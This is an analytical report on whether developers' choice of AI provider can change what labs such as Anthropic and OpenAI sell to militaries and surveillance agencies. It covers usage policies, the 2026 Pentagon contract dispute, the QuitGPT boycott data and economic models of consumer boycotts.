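# Can developers' choice of AI provider change what labs sell to militaries and surveillance agencies?

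## What do developers buy from AI labs, and what do the labs' rules say about war and surveillance?

A handful of companies ("labs"), including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, train the most capable AI models and rent them out. Many of their customers are downstream developers, the people and companies that build products such as coding assistants or customer-service bots on these models. Others are governments, and since 2024 the labs have been increasingly open about selling to militaries and intelligence agencies. Some developers object, and some have chosen or dropped a lab because of what it lets the military do. It is still unclear whether these choices change what the labs do.

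The question became pressing in February 2026, when Anthropic refused to let the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, use its models without two restrictions. OpenAI closed a deal with the department a day after Anthropic published its refusal, so developers could compare how two leading labs dealt with the military.

A customer who dislikes what a firm is doing can leave for another supplier, or stay and complain in the hope that the firm will change. The economist Albert Hirschman called these responses exit and voice. To do either, a developer has to know what the lab allows, which takes some research.

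### How a developer buys a model

A developer can buy access to a model directly from a lab through its API (application programming interface), which lets the developer's software send requests to the model. The developer opens an account and gets a secret key. When someone uses the developer's product, the product sends text and the key to the lab's servers, where the model writes a reply. The lab bills the developer for the amount of text in the request and the reply. The developer never holds a copy of the model. The lab can see the traffic (within whatever privacy terms it has agreed to), change its rules, and close the account.

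Many developers instead buy the same models through a cloud company, such as Amazon Web Services or Microsoft, that resells them alongside storage and computing power. The rules that apply then depend on the lab and the reseller. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* covers customers who use its model, Claude, through cloud providers and authorised resellers, as well as the end users of any product that includes Claude. In 2023 OpenAI still banned military use, but Microsoft, which had a contract with the Pentagon, held a licence to OpenAI's technology and offered it through its Azure cloud under different rules. According to TechRadar, several OpenAI employees have since revealed that the Pentagon used the models that way. A developer who chose OpenAI in 2023 for its ban on military use would have been relying on a rule that did not cover Azure.

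Makers of open-weight models, such as Meta with its Llama family, publish the model's parameters, the numbers that training produces. Anyone with suitable hardware can then run the model without buying from its maker. The maker can attach a licence with conditions, but it does not see users' traffic and has no account to close.

### Whom a usage policy binds

A usage policy, or acceptable-use policy, is a lab's published list of what customers may and may not do with its models. Customers accept it when they sign up. OpenAI also requires business customers, such as developers, to hold the users of their products to its policies. Anthropic enforces its policy with automated detection and monitoring, and may warn customers or slow, suspend or end their access.

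For ordinary customers, both labs' rules on war and surveillance are fairly strict. Anthropic's current version took effect on 12 November 2026, according to ConductAtlas, an automated tracker of companies' terms. Customers may not use Claude to design, produce or test weapons, to write software for targeting or fire control, or to arm a drone. They may not use it to track a person without consent through location, biometrics, communications or associations, and Anthropic names facial recognition, predictive policing and "battlefield management" as examples. The rules restrict uses, and Anthropic states that they exclude no industry as such, so an arms manufacturer can presumably use Claude to run its payroll.

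OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, forbid "weapons development, procurement, or use" and real-time biometric identification in public places. Anyone who wants to use OpenAI's models for national security, law enforcement or intelligence needs the company's review and approval first.

Anthropic reserves the right to adjust its usage restrictions by contract to fit certain government customers' missions and legal powers, if it judges the remaining safeguards adequate. In June 2024, it described exceptions that already let selected agencies use Claude for lawful foreign intelligence analysis, such as spotting covert influence campaigns or warning of possible military action. OpenAI can also grant a specific partner an exception, which applies only to that partner and use, under the agreed conditions.

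Anthropic's usage policy mostly describes what the developer has agreed to, so a developer would be mistaken to conclude from it that no army can use Claude for targeting. To find out what an army may do, the developer has to look at the government contract, and then at what the lab has refused, what it has tolerated, and whether it has kept to its own terms when doing so hurt its interests. The contracts are the hardest of these to see. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) is based on more than 400 pages of contract documents that the outlet had to sue to get, many of them heavily redacted by the government.

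### How the labs dropped their bans

Until January 2024, OpenAI banned all "military and warfare" uses. It then deleted the phrase, and in its changelog for 10 January it described the update as an effort "to be clearer and provide more service-specific guidance", without mentioning the military. After The Intercept reported the deletion, OpenAI replied in a statement quoted by The Washington Times (2024) that it still forbade customers to harm people, develop weapons or conduct communications surveillance, but that some national security work fitted its mission. It was already working with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, on tools for securing open-source software.

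In November 2024, Meta opened Llama to the US government for national security work. *Big AI Pursues Military Contracts*, an article on the site of the education company DeepLearning.AI, calls this a major change in Meta's policy. Around the same time, Anthropic arranged to offer Claude to US defence and intelligence agencies. Both companies worked through established government contractors to meet security and procurement rules.

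Google followed in February 2025, when it withdrew a public pledge not to build AI for surveillance, or technology whose main purpose is to injure people. It had adopted the pledge in 2018, after employees protested against its work on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage.

OpenAI and Meta loosened rules on what customers may do, while Google dropped a promise about what it would build. Either way, a lab can rewrite its published rules whenever it likes, and a developer who chose the lab for those rules has no contractual right to hold it to them.

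### The Pentagon awards of July 2025

On 14 July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2025) announced awards of up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. The labs were to develop "agentic AI workflows", systems that carry out multi-step tasks with some independence, for a range of military missions.

A ceiling is the most that the Pentagon may spend under an award, and the money it has committed can be far less. Press coverage tends to repeat the ceiling as though it were revenue. For OpenAI's award, HigherGov's contract database entry *HQ08832590012* shows about $2 million committed by the end of March 2026, or one percent of the ceiling. OpenAI may have received other payments under other agreements, so this is only a minimum for what it has earned from the military.

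Sources also differ slightly on how long the agreements last. Anthropic described its award as a two-year prototype agreement, and Bowden (2025), in *Pentagon Awards Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI Contracts*, gave two years for all four. But the database lists OpenAI's agreement as starting on 16 June 2025 and ending one year later, an end date the Pentagon afterwards moved to June 2027.

The documents that The Intercept obtained describe an arrangement more like a partnership than a software sale. All four labs agreed to brief the Pentagon on how well their models perform and where the technology is heading, and to run simulated scenarios with military staff. The Pentagon could share briefings on its missions, threats and plans. The contracts' stated aim is to improve "military advantage, military utility" and military decision-making, and they mention refining models for intelligence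 analysis, cybersecurity and "autonomous systems". Sophia Goodfriend, a Cambridge researcher who studies machine learning in war, told The Intercept that the closeness of the work "casts some doubt on the supposed contractual limits" that the labs advertise.

That suspicion seems reasonable, but the phrase "autonomous systems" is weak evidence on its own. It could cover a missile that picks its own targets, an unarmed supply vehicle, or software that patches networks. The government redacted the descriptions of what it later added to the order, so the documents don't show which meaning applies.

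### "Any lawful use"

The 2026 conflict began when the Pentagon changed what it wanted from these contracts. On 9 January, the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, sent senior leaders a memorandum setting out the department's strategy for artificial intelligence (Department of War, 2026). *Tech leader*, an article from the R Street Institute, a Washington think tank, reproduces the relevant passage. Hegseth told the department to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications" and gave officials 180 days, until early July, to put standard "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services.

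An "any lawful use" clause lets the customer do anything with the model that the law permits, whatever the lab's usage policy says. On paper, the clause changes nothing for illegal uses. It matters for uses that are legal today but that a lab would still like to refuse. The standard example is the detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations that US agencies can buy from commercial brokers without a warrant. An agency may feed those records to a model if its contract has only the bare clause, but not if the lab has added a limit against mass domestic surveillance.

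### What Anthropic's two limits cover

In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (26 February 2026), Anthropic's chief executive wrote that the Pentagon had said it would contract only with labs that accepted "any lawful use" and removed their safeguards in two areas. Anthropic refused. The department then designated the company a supply-chain risk, which shuts a supplier out of defence work, and an appeals court let the designation stand in September, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

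The first use limit is mass domestic surveillance. Amodei's argument was that some of it is legal only because the law has not caught up: AI can assemble scattered and individually harmless records into a full picture of anyone's life, automatically and at huge scale. The limit leaves a good deal open:

- **Foreign surveillance.** Amodei wrote that Anthropic supports lawful foreign intelligence and counterintelligence. People outside the United States get no protection from this limit, however many of them an agency watches.
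- **Surveillance of particular people at home.** The word "mass" does real work here, and Amodei did not say where it begins.
- **Non-citizens living in the United States.** Amodei wrote about "Americans" and did not define "domestic" further.

The second limit is on fully autonomous weapons, by which Amodei meant weapons that choose and attack targets without any human involvement. It does not cover systems in which a model proposes targets and a person approves each strike, and Amodei called partially autonomous weapons, like those in use in Ukraine, vital to the defence of democracy. The limit is also provisional. Amodei's main reason for it was that today's models are not reliable enough. He added that fully autonomous weapons may one day prove critical to national defence and that Anthropic had offered to help make them more reliable. Developers who think machines should never decide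 to kill can therefore count on Anthropic's support only temporarily, if at all.

Anthropic still offered the department everything outside its two limits. The department already used Claude widely for intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations, and Amodei wrote that Anthropic had never objected to a particular military operation. The Intercept cites a Wall Street Journal report from March 2026 that US Central Command used Anthropic's models in the bombardment of Iran, including for "target identification". If a person made the decision to strike, this use breached neither limit, though the usage policy plainly forbids it for ordinary customers.

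### Where the labs stood in late 2026

The table's rows for Anthropic and OpenAI draw on the companies' own policies and statements. The other six rows draw on military agreements and announcements, which leave several points open. A dash marks each of these points.

| Lab | Weapons | Domestic surveillance | Foreign surveillance | "Any lawful use" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Ordinary customers: no weapons work or targeting. Military: no fully autonomous weapons | Ordinary customers: no tracking without consent. Military: no mass surveillance | Lawful foreign intelligence allowed by contract | Refused, February 2026 |
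| OpenAI | Ordinary customers: no weapons work. Military: no use of force without "appropriate human judgment"; targeting possible after review | No mass surveillance; other security and police uses need approval | Intelligence operations possible with approval | Accepted as "all lawful purposes", with limits written alongside |
| Google | Contract wording against autonomous weapons without human oversight | Contract wording against mass surveillance | – | Accepted as "any lawful government purpose" |
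| xAI | – | – | – | Accepted |
| Microsoft | – | – | – | Accepted as "lawful operational use" |
| Amazon | – | – | – | Accepted as "lawful operational use" |
| Meta | Llama open to US national security users since 2024 | – | – | Not among the eight firms of May 2026 |
| Mistral | – | – | – | Not among the eight firms of May 2026 |

The Department of War's announcement of 1 May 2026, *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, lists the eight firms: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. SpaceX is on the list partly because it now includes xAI, according to Senator Warren's *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026). Fortune (2026) also lists xAI among the labs that accepted "any lawful purpose" on classified networks. Absence from the list is weak evidence of restraint. Meta and Mistral, a French company, for example, may have stayed out for commercial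 reasons or may sell to armies in other ways.

Google's contract with the Pentagon, as quoted by The Next Web, describes the system as "not intended for" domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without proper human oversight, and adds that the Pentagon "should not" use it in those ways. That reads more like an expectation than a prohibition, and 9to5Google reports that Google has no right to veto the government's lawful operational decisions.

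OpenAI's and Anthropic's rules seem closer than the February quarrel suggests, and the remaining differences are in the definitions. OpenAI set out its limits for governments in July 2026, in principles that also apply to its existing Pentagon work, according to OpenAI's *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026). OpenAI asks that people make informed decisions about the conditions of a weapon's deployment (the type of target, the area and the duration), but does not insist that a person approve each action the weapon takes. A drone that a commander releases over a defined zone for an hour to hunt a defined kind of vehicle might meet that standard. Under Anthropic's definition, the same drone selects and engages targets with nobody in the loop, and Anthropic would for now refuse to power it.

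OpenAI's principles on domestic surveillance are more explicit than Anthropic's in one respect, because they cover both a government's own population and "other people within its jurisdiction", which includes non-citizens. But they rule out only "unauthorized or unconstrained" monitoring, so they might allow a program that Congress had authorised with some constraints. Amodei objected to surveillance that the law already permits. OpenAI has since moved closer to his position on bought data. Its *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) records that an amendment in March 2026 excluded such data from its Pentagon contract.

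Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic rules out foreign intelligence work. As of March, OpenAI's contract excluded the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, but the company can sign a separate agreement with them. A developer worried mainly about surveillance of people outside the United States therefore has little to gain by switching between the two labs. One who worries about autonomous weapons has a clearer reason to prefer Anthropic, at least until its models become reliable enough that its stated objection no longer applies.

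## Did customers change OpenAI's Pentagon contract in 2026?

OpenAI rewrote part of its Pentagon contract three days after announcing it, while Americans were deleting the ChatGPT app at several times the usual rate. People who think customers can change a lab's military work will probably cite this episode first. But most of the customers who visibly reacted were app users rather than downstream developers, and OpenAI's staff, outside lawyers and the press were also attacking the contract that weekend.

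### Five days in February and March

On Thursday 26 February, Amodei published Anthropic's refusal to drop its two use limits. He said the Pentagon had threatened to force their removal under the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to serve national defence. The same day, Google and OpenAI employees began signing an open letter titled "We Will Not Be Divided". It asked the leaders of both companies to keep refusing to let the Pentagon use their models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing without human oversight. More than 200 people had signed by Friday, according to Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026).

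By then the Pentagon was already negotiating with both companies. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had told staff that he shared Anthropic's "red lines" and wanted a deal that excluded the same uses. According to Axios' *Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight* (2026), OpenAI hoped to enforce them by keeping control of its own monitoring, sending researchers with security clearances to watch how the military used the models, and running the models only in the cloud, so that nobody could install them in a weapon.

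On Friday 27 February, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply-chain risk. Late that night, Altman announced that OpenAI would deploy its models on the Pentagon's classified networks. He said the agreement reflected OpenAI's principles against domestic mass surveillance and in favour of human responsibility for the use of force, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic's* (2026).

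OpenAI published an excerpt of the contract on Saturday, and critics went through it line by line. Altman took questions on X that night and conceded that the deal "was definitely rushed, and the optics don't look good" (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman defends decision to strike Pentagon deal*). Leo Gao, who works on AI safety at OpenAI, publicly called the contract's extra restrictions "window dressing". Someone covered the pavement outside the company's San Francisco office in hostile chalk graffiti.

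On Monday 2 March, Altman wrote to employees that OpenAI had been trying to calm things down, "but I think it just looked opportunistic and sloppy", and then posted the memo on X. He had asked Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who led the negotiations, to rework the contract. OpenAI published the new wording the same day as the memo. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the two sides had agreed on the wording but had not yet formally signed it.

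### What the new terms added, and what they left alone

OpenAI has published only parts of the contract, saying government rules bar it from releasing the rest. Those parts are enough to compare the first version with the revised one.

| Subject | Wording of 28 February | After 2 March |
|---|---|---|
| General permission | "All lawful purposes" | Unchanged |
| Domestic surveillance | No "unconstrained monitoring" of US persons' private information | No intentional domestic surveillance of US persons and nationals |
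| Data bought from brokers | Not mentioned | No deliberate tracking of US persons with "commercially acquired" personal data |
| Defence intelligence agencies | Not excluded | Excluded, unless they sign up separately |
| Autonomous weapons | The model may not "independently direct" them where law or Pentagon policy requires human control | Unchanged |

The clause on bought data is the clearest gain. Katrina Mulligan, who runs OpenAI's national security partnerships, had argued during the weekend that "we can't protect against a government agency buying commercially available datasets". The new clause doesn't stop agencies from buying such datasets, but it bars them from using OpenAI's models to track Americans with them. *Sam Altman says OpenAI is renegotiating with the Pentagon* (Nolan, 2026) summarises reporting in The Atlantic that Anthropic had sought similar guarantees, and that this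 was one of the main points on which its talks collapsed. OpenAI therefore seems to have obtained on Monday something close to what the Pentagon had refused Anthropic a few days before.

The exclusion of the intelligence agencies is a little weaker. Mulligan named the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications; the Defense Intelligence Agency; and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite imagery. But the two clauses that OpenAI published don't mention them. The company says the department "affirmed" the exclusion, and Altman wrote that a "follow-on modification" to the contract would be enough to bring the agencies in.

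OpenAI kept the contract, including the permission for all lawful purposes and the original weapons clause. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a legal think tank, welcomed the new surveillance language as a significant improvement but added, "It does not address autonomous weapons concerns, nor does it claim to." OpenAI argued that a model running only in the cloud could not power an autonomous weapon. It did not publish broader principles on the use of force until July, long after the boycott had left the headlines. The new surveillance clauses also depend on the words "intentionally" and "deliberate", which, as Tech Policy Press pointed out, could undercut much of the clauses' value.

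### How many people left ChatGPT?

The best numbers come from Sensor Tower, a firm that estimates app use. Lee (2026), in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*, reported that US uninstalls of ChatGPT rose 295% on Saturday 28 February from the day before. One-star reviews of the app rose 775% that Saturday. From 28 February to 3 March, daily uninstalls were on average 200% higher than in the previous 30 days.

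Lee gives no absolute number of uninstalls, so four times the usual number could still be very few people. Deleting the app also doesn't cancel a subscription. Daily use changed much less. ChatGPT's daily users in the US fell 13% on Saturday and another 5% on Sunday, but that left them only 2% below the previous week, so much of the drop was probably the usual weekend decline. Worldwide, daily users rose 3% on Monday. Downloads rose 14% on Friday and fell 13% on Saturday, returning to about Thursday's level.

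Claude gained more than ChatGPT lost, relative to its size. Its app reached first place in Apple's US App Store on Saturday, and on Monday 2 March it beat ChatGPT in daily US downloads for the first time. Two details in Lee's data complicate the idea that these were people fleeing OpenAI:

- Claude's US downloads rose 37% on Friday, and Altman only announced his deal late that night. Many of the new users must have been reacting to Anthropic's refusal, or just to a week of front-page coverage. Researchers call it a buycott when people buy from a firm on purpose to reward its conduct, and Friday's rise looks more like a buycott than a boycott.
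- The app stood at 124th place on 28 January and had risen to somewhere in the twenties by 22 February, four days before Amodei published his refusal. It had therefore made about 100 of its 123 places before the week in question.

ChatGPT's mobile audience was still about 60 times the size of Claude's, so a small fraction of ChatGPT's users trying Claude would look like a large surge for Claude but be barely noticeable for OpenAI.

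### QuitGPT's numbers

QuitGPT, the campaign that most press coverage credited with the exodus, began before the contract. Activists started it after public records showed that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife had each given $12.5 million to MAGA Inc., a political fund that supports Trump. The organisers also objected to Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the US deportation agency, using OpenAI's models. An early report, TechRadar's *The 'QuitGPT' movement is targeting ChatGPT with a boycott*, gave the number of signed pledges on the campaign's website as just over 17,000.

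The claimed total then rose quickly. Tom's Guide's *QuitGPT is going viral* and Townhall reported 700,000 while the complaints were still about ICE and the donations. Farrant's *'Cancel ChatGPT': AI boycott surges after OpenAI-Pentagon military deal* reported 1.5 million within days of the Pentagon deal, and the claimed total soon reached 2.5 million. By June the campaign's website claimed 4 million.

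The 700,000 figure appears to be an earlier reading of the running total that later reached 2.5 million, not a stricter count of pledges that corrects it. If so, more than a quarter of the 2.5 million had joined over other grievances, before OpenAI had a classified contract.

None of these totals is a count of lost customers. Fox 4's *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal* says the 2.5 million includes people who cancelled a subscription, pledged to stop using the app, or shared news of the boycott on social media. TechRounder found on the campaign's website that the organisers estimate the total from signatures on the site, how often people shared posts about the boycott, and data on app use. This method seems to allow one person who signed, posted and uninstalled to be counted three times. Several outlets still reported the totals as lost users. Dazed, for example,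 wrote that ChatGPT had lost "a reported 1.5 million users".

ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users at the time. Even if all 2.5 million were real people who left, they would have made up about 0.3% of users.

The organisers later offered a narrower estimate in *Raving Against the Machine*, an interview on the site of Psst.org, a nonprofit that helps tech workers disclose information. They believed they had directly caused over 200,000 cancellations and so cut OpenAI's market value by $1.5 billion. Psst.org did not verify either number. The market value claim is hard to believe, since OpenAI's shares did not trade publicly and the loss works out at $7,500 per cancelled subscription. The number of cancellations is at least plausible. If each of those subscribers had paid $20 a month, OpenAI would have lost $48 million a year, a significant amount but not enough to threaten the company.

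### What happened after March

ChatGPT's share of the AI assistant market fell from above 50% in January to 46.4% at the end of May, according to Sensor Tower, when Google's Gemini had 27.7% and Claude had 10.3%. Fortune (2026) reported these figures along with the February spike in uninstalls, which it took as a sign that brand trust matters to users.

It may well matter, but the share figure is poor evidence for it. Digital Today gives the monthly users behind the percentages: 1.1 billion for ChatGPT, 662 million for Gemini and 245 million for Claude. Dividing 1.1 billion by 46.4% gives a total of about 2.4 billion, and the other two shares fit that total almost exactly. So the "market" seems to be the sum of every assistant's monthly users, and a person who uses two assistants is counted twice. Someone who tried Claude in March and kept using ChatGPT would have lowered ChatGPT's share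 without OpenAI losing a user.

ChatGPT's user numbers kept growing. By June it had become the fastest app to reach a billion monthly users, up 62% in a year, according to TechSpot's *ChatGPT becomes the fastest app to reach 1 billion monthly active users* (2026). Claude's user numbers had grown 640% from a far smaller base. The firm Graphite instead counted sessions, or separate visits to six chatbots' websites and apps. EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026) reports a record 61.35 billion ChatGPT sessions in September, over 81% of the total. The 35-point gap between this share and May's doesn't mean ChatGPT had won back that much market share, because frequent users weigh much more heavily in a count of sessions than in a count of people. But the record makes a lasting collapse in use very unlikely.

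Rivals might also have gained ground for many other reasons. OpenAI had begun showing advertisements in ChatGPT, which Anthropic mocked in a Super Bowl commercial. Pearl (2026), in *For the First Time, ChatGPT Reportedly Has Less Than Half*, adds that OpenAI was shifting its focus to business customers and closed its video app, Sora, in the same period. An analyst at Sensor Tower credited the rivals' growth to better models and more positive market sentiment. Anthropic had also just released a feature that let people transfer another chatbot's memory of them, which made Claude easier to try.

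Gemini's user numbers fit the ethical explanation poorly. At the end of May it had well over twice as many users as Claude, and QuitGPT had suggested it as an alternative to ChatGPT. But by then Google had accepted "any lawful government purpose" in its own Pentagon contract, so people who moved to Gemini to avoid military AI ended up with a company that had agreed to supply it. People who moved for other reasons are not evidence about the boycott.

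### Customers, staff, lawyers and the press

The main evidence that customers changed the contract is timing. Uninstalls jumped on Saturday, and by Monday Altman had gone back to the Pentagon. OpenAI could presumably see cancellations within hours, without waiting for Sensor Tower's data. Companies rarely reopen a government contract three days after announcing it, and OpenAI did so while its app was getting thousands of one-star reviews a day.

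But the revision follows the criticisms of lawyers and journalists much more closely than the boycotters' demands. QuitGPT's organisers had three main demands: an end to executives' donations to Trump and to the tech industry's political funds, a refusal to supply AI for mass surveillance of Americans, and a refusal to supply it for lethal autonomous weapons. OpenAI made changes only on surveillance, where it closed specific gaps that specialists had found. One was bought data, which people questioning Altman on X had raised. Another was Executive Order 12333, under which intelligence agencies collect communications abroad and sweep up some Americans' messages. Mike Masnick, who founded the technology blog Techdirt, argued that because of that order the agreement "absolutely does allow for domestic surveillance", as Fortune (2026) reported. Two days after OpenAI published its excerpt, the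 contract's surveillance limits covered bought data, and the contract excluded the agencies that would use the order.

Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, gave much the same account at the time. TechRadar quotes Brown as writing that over the weekend it "became clear" that the original language "left legitimate questions unanswered", especially about new ways AI could enable legal surveillance. Brown did not mention cancellations.

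Staff had a different kind of influence, since OpenAI needs its researchers and they can work elsewhere. Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in 'solidarity' with Anthropic* reported over 450 signatures on the open letter, only about 50 of them from OpenAI. Dazed later reported 100 from OpenAI and 872 from Google. Aidan McLaughlin, a research scientist, wrote on X "I personally don't think this deal was worth it", and the post drew nearly 500,000 views. Caitlin Kalinowski, who had led OpenAI's hardware and robotics work, resigned over the controversy, according to Fortune (2026). Altman's "sloppy" memo went to employees before it became a public apology, and Kahn judged that the executives' weekend campaign on X was partly aimed at them too.

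A rough comparison with Google gives some support to the view that customers influenced OpenAI's contract. Nearly nine times as many Google employees as OpenAI employees signed the letter, but Google faced no consumer boycott of comparable size over the issue, and it accepted loose "should not" wording on surveillance and weapons. If staff protest alone had been enough, Google would probably have secured firmer wording. The comparison is far from exact, because Google signed later, when the precedent was set and the press was paying less attention. Still, it suggests that public anger at OpenAI had an effect beyond that of the employees' signatures.

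The Pentagon also had its own reasons to agree. It had just broken with the lab most deeply embedded in its classified work, and it wanted replacements. Fortune (2026) reported that Michael told a podcast he wanted all the labs on "the same exact terms because I need redundancy". A Pentagon official told Axios that the new language showed the dispute "was never about 'mass surveillance' in the first place". If the department had no plans to use OpenAI's models that way, it gave up little by agreeing. A boycott that demanded a larger concession, such as a veto over autonomous weapons, would have been a harder test, and neither side changed its position on that point.

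Before any customers left, Altman had also told staff that he wanted the surveillance exclusion, so OpenAI would likely have fixed the most embarrassing gaps eventually even without a boycott. The boycott probably sped up the fix by making the first draft harder to defend for another week. The lawyers and the press seem to have decided most of what went into the fix. Only OpenAI could show how much weight Altman gave to lost subscribers, as opposed to unhappy researchers or bad headlines, by releasing its cancellation figures and the internal discussion around them.

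The amendment did not end the protest either. The American Bazaar (2026) was still reporting a growing backlash a week later, and the organisers of QuitGPT continued the boycott because OpenAI had not met their demands. As far as OpenAI's published account shows, the company made no further change to the contract in response. Any power customers had over OpenAI seems to have been strongest in the first few days, when the story was new and the company's position was hard to defend.

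### Did any developers leave?

The evidence so far concerns people who use a chatbot. Press coverage of the episode names no downstream developer that moved its API spending away from OpenAI because of the Pentagon contract. Some may well have done so, since a small firm can change suppliers without telling anybody, and no outside company publishes estimates of API traffic as Sensor Tower does for apps. But the lack of named examples is striking given how eagerly reporters were looking for defections.

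In the best-documented case of a developer dropping a lab that week, the developer left Anthropic, whose use limits it saw as a business risk. Kindo, a Los Angeles start-up that makes AI tools for security engineers, stopped writing code with Claude within hours of Hegseth's announcement. Its founder, Ron Williams, told Upstarts Media's *A Startup's Guide To The Anthropic Vs. Pentagon Showdown* that some of Kindo's customers sell to the government and that it could not treat the designation as an empty threat. Williams also objected to Anthropic's stance itself, asking what other uses the founders of AI labs would want to stop "when their personal values shift over time".

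Upstarts Media spoke to about a dozen founders and investors, all with some connection to defence technology, and Kindo's reaction was unusual even among them. Others planned to keep using Claude until someone formally told them to stop. One investor said "no one wants to switch, because Claude is the best". The sample is skewed, since founders who sell to the military are especially unlikely to boycott a lab for doing the same. But it shows that quality and the trouble of switching kept customers with Claude even when the government was pushing them to leave.

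The closest any institution has come to an organised departure is a petition at the University of Edinburgh. QuitGPT's organisers say one person there gathered 500 signatures urging the university to cancel a contract worth over a million dollars a year. They did not report that the university had cancelled it.

Ramp, which provides corporate cards and bill payment, tracks what share of its business customers pay each AI lab. Anthropic's share rose from 24.4% in February to 30.6% in March, the month of the boycott, according to Ramp's *As AI adoption crosses 50%, the tokenmaxxing economy splits off and up* (2026). This was the largest monthly gain in three years of tracking. OpenAI's share fell only slightly, from about 35.4% to 35.2%. The February figure is inferred from the 11-point gap between the two labs reported in Ramp's *What drives AI adoption?* Nearly all of Anthropic's gain therefore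 came from businesses that had not been paying it before and were not, on balance, leaving OpenAI.

Ramp's *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption* reported that OpenAI's share fell by 2.9 points to 32.3% in April, while Anthropic's rose to 34.4% and passed it for the first time. The drop could include a fair number of customers who left OpenAI on principle. But Anthropic had already quadrupled its share over the previous year, mostly before the dispute, and demand for its coding tools was strong. Ramp's index also counts any payment to a lab, whether for API use or staff subscriptions, without recording the reason, so it can't distinguish a developer who closed its OpenAI account over the Pentagon contract from one who thought Claude wrote better code.

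## How would a lost API customer enter a lab's decision?

When a developer closes its account, the lab loses the profit on that account. It may also learn something about what its other customers will do next. If the departure becomes public, the lab may find it harder to hire researchers or raise money. Most accounts are too small for the lost profit to matter, so a single developer's influence has to come mainly from what other people learn from the departure.

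### Leaving as a warning

Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) is mostly about firms whose quality slips without the managers intending it. Some customers notice and leave, revenue falls, and the managers look for the cause and fix it. This requires both alert customers, whose departure warns the firm, and inert customers, who stay and give it time to recover (Flossbach von Storch Research Institute, 2023). If every customer were alert, the firm might collapse before it could fix the problem.

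The labs have plenty of inert customers. But the managers Hirschman describes have made a mistake and want to hear about it, whereas a lab that signs an "any lawful use" clause does so on purpose, knowing that some customers will object. When customers leave, the lab can learn only that the clause costs more than it expected.

Hirschman also argued that customers who can easily leave have less reason to complain, but that a firm takes complaints more seriously when it knows the customer could go. A developer who has tested a rival's model and writes to the lab before switching therefore probably has more influence than one who cancels without saying why. Developers often change models for price, speed or quality, and a lab that sees only a closed account will most likely assume it was for one of those reasons.

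### Boycotts as information

The Stanford economist David Baron used the term "private politics" for conflicts that the parties try to resolve without relying on the law or government (*Private Politics*, 2003). In his 2001 model, an activist wants a firm to change its practices and has influence because the public might support the cause (*Private Politics, Corporate Social Responsibility, and Integrated Strategy*).

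In Baron's theory, boycotts happen because the activist and the firm don't know exactly how much the public cares, and a boycott is partly a way of finding out. If they did know, the activist would usually ask for roughly what a boycott could win, and the firm would agree. On this view, the uninstalls of February 2026 mattered to OpenAI more as a measure of how many others might follow than for the lost subscriptions.

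So counting boycotts also understates their influence. Baron (2003), in *Going Head to Head*, compares them to the presidential veto. Presidents veto few bills, but Congress writes bills with the veto in mind. A lab may likewise turn down or soften a contract because it expects trouble, and outsiders would see no boycott. This makes the theory hard to refute. Baron distinguishes concessions that a firm makes for profit, out of altruism, and under threat, and customers can take no credit for the altruistic ones. Anthropic's refusal could have come from any of these motives, or a mixture.

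Baron advises that the best targets sell consumer goods that people can easily replace, such as petrol, and that firms selling to other businesses are less vulnerable. This is less encouraging for developers because an API is a business product, although OpenAI also has a very large consumer business.

Baron adds that a reputation for responsibility can become a liability. After BP presented itself as the greenest oil company, environmental groups used that image to press it over drilling in Alaska. Anthropic probably faces the same risk. If it dropped its two limits, it would disappoint customers who chose it because of them, whereas xAI has no such customers to lose.

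### Why a boycott by 10% of buyers changes less than 10% of firms

*Exit versus Voice* (Broccardo, Hart and Zingales, 2022) compares boycotts, divestment and shareholder votes in a single model. In the model, many identical firms each either pollute, causing harm h, or pay a fixed cost δ to produce cleanly. Consumers know which firms pollute. Some consumers put a weight λ, between 0 and 1, on other people's welfare when they decide what to buy, so a consumer with λ = 0.1 would pay up to ten cents to spare others a dollar of harm.

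Suppose that a fraction θ of consumers refuses to buy from polluters. Out of N firms, the number that become clean is

θN − δθ(1 − θ) / τ

where τ measures how much the price has to fall for a consumer to buy one more unit. The term θN is what a proportional response would give. The rest is leakage: the boycott makes dirty goods cheaper, people who don't care buy more of them, and some firms find it worthwhile to stay dirty. With 100 firms, δ/τ = 50 (a value chosen for illustration) and 10% of consumers boycotting, 5.5 firms become clean instead of 10. If δ/τ is larger than N, a small boycott changes no firm at all.

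In Broccardo and colleagues' model, if even the most concerned consumer's λh is less than three quarters of δ, the only stable outcome is that nobody boycotts. So a stable boycott requires the most concerned consumers to be willing to pay most of the cost of the clean-up themselves. *Exit vs. Voice*, a short summary by Broccardo, Hart and Zingales, adds that at roughly the levels of concern found in experiments, nobody boycotts unless the pollution is extremely harmful.

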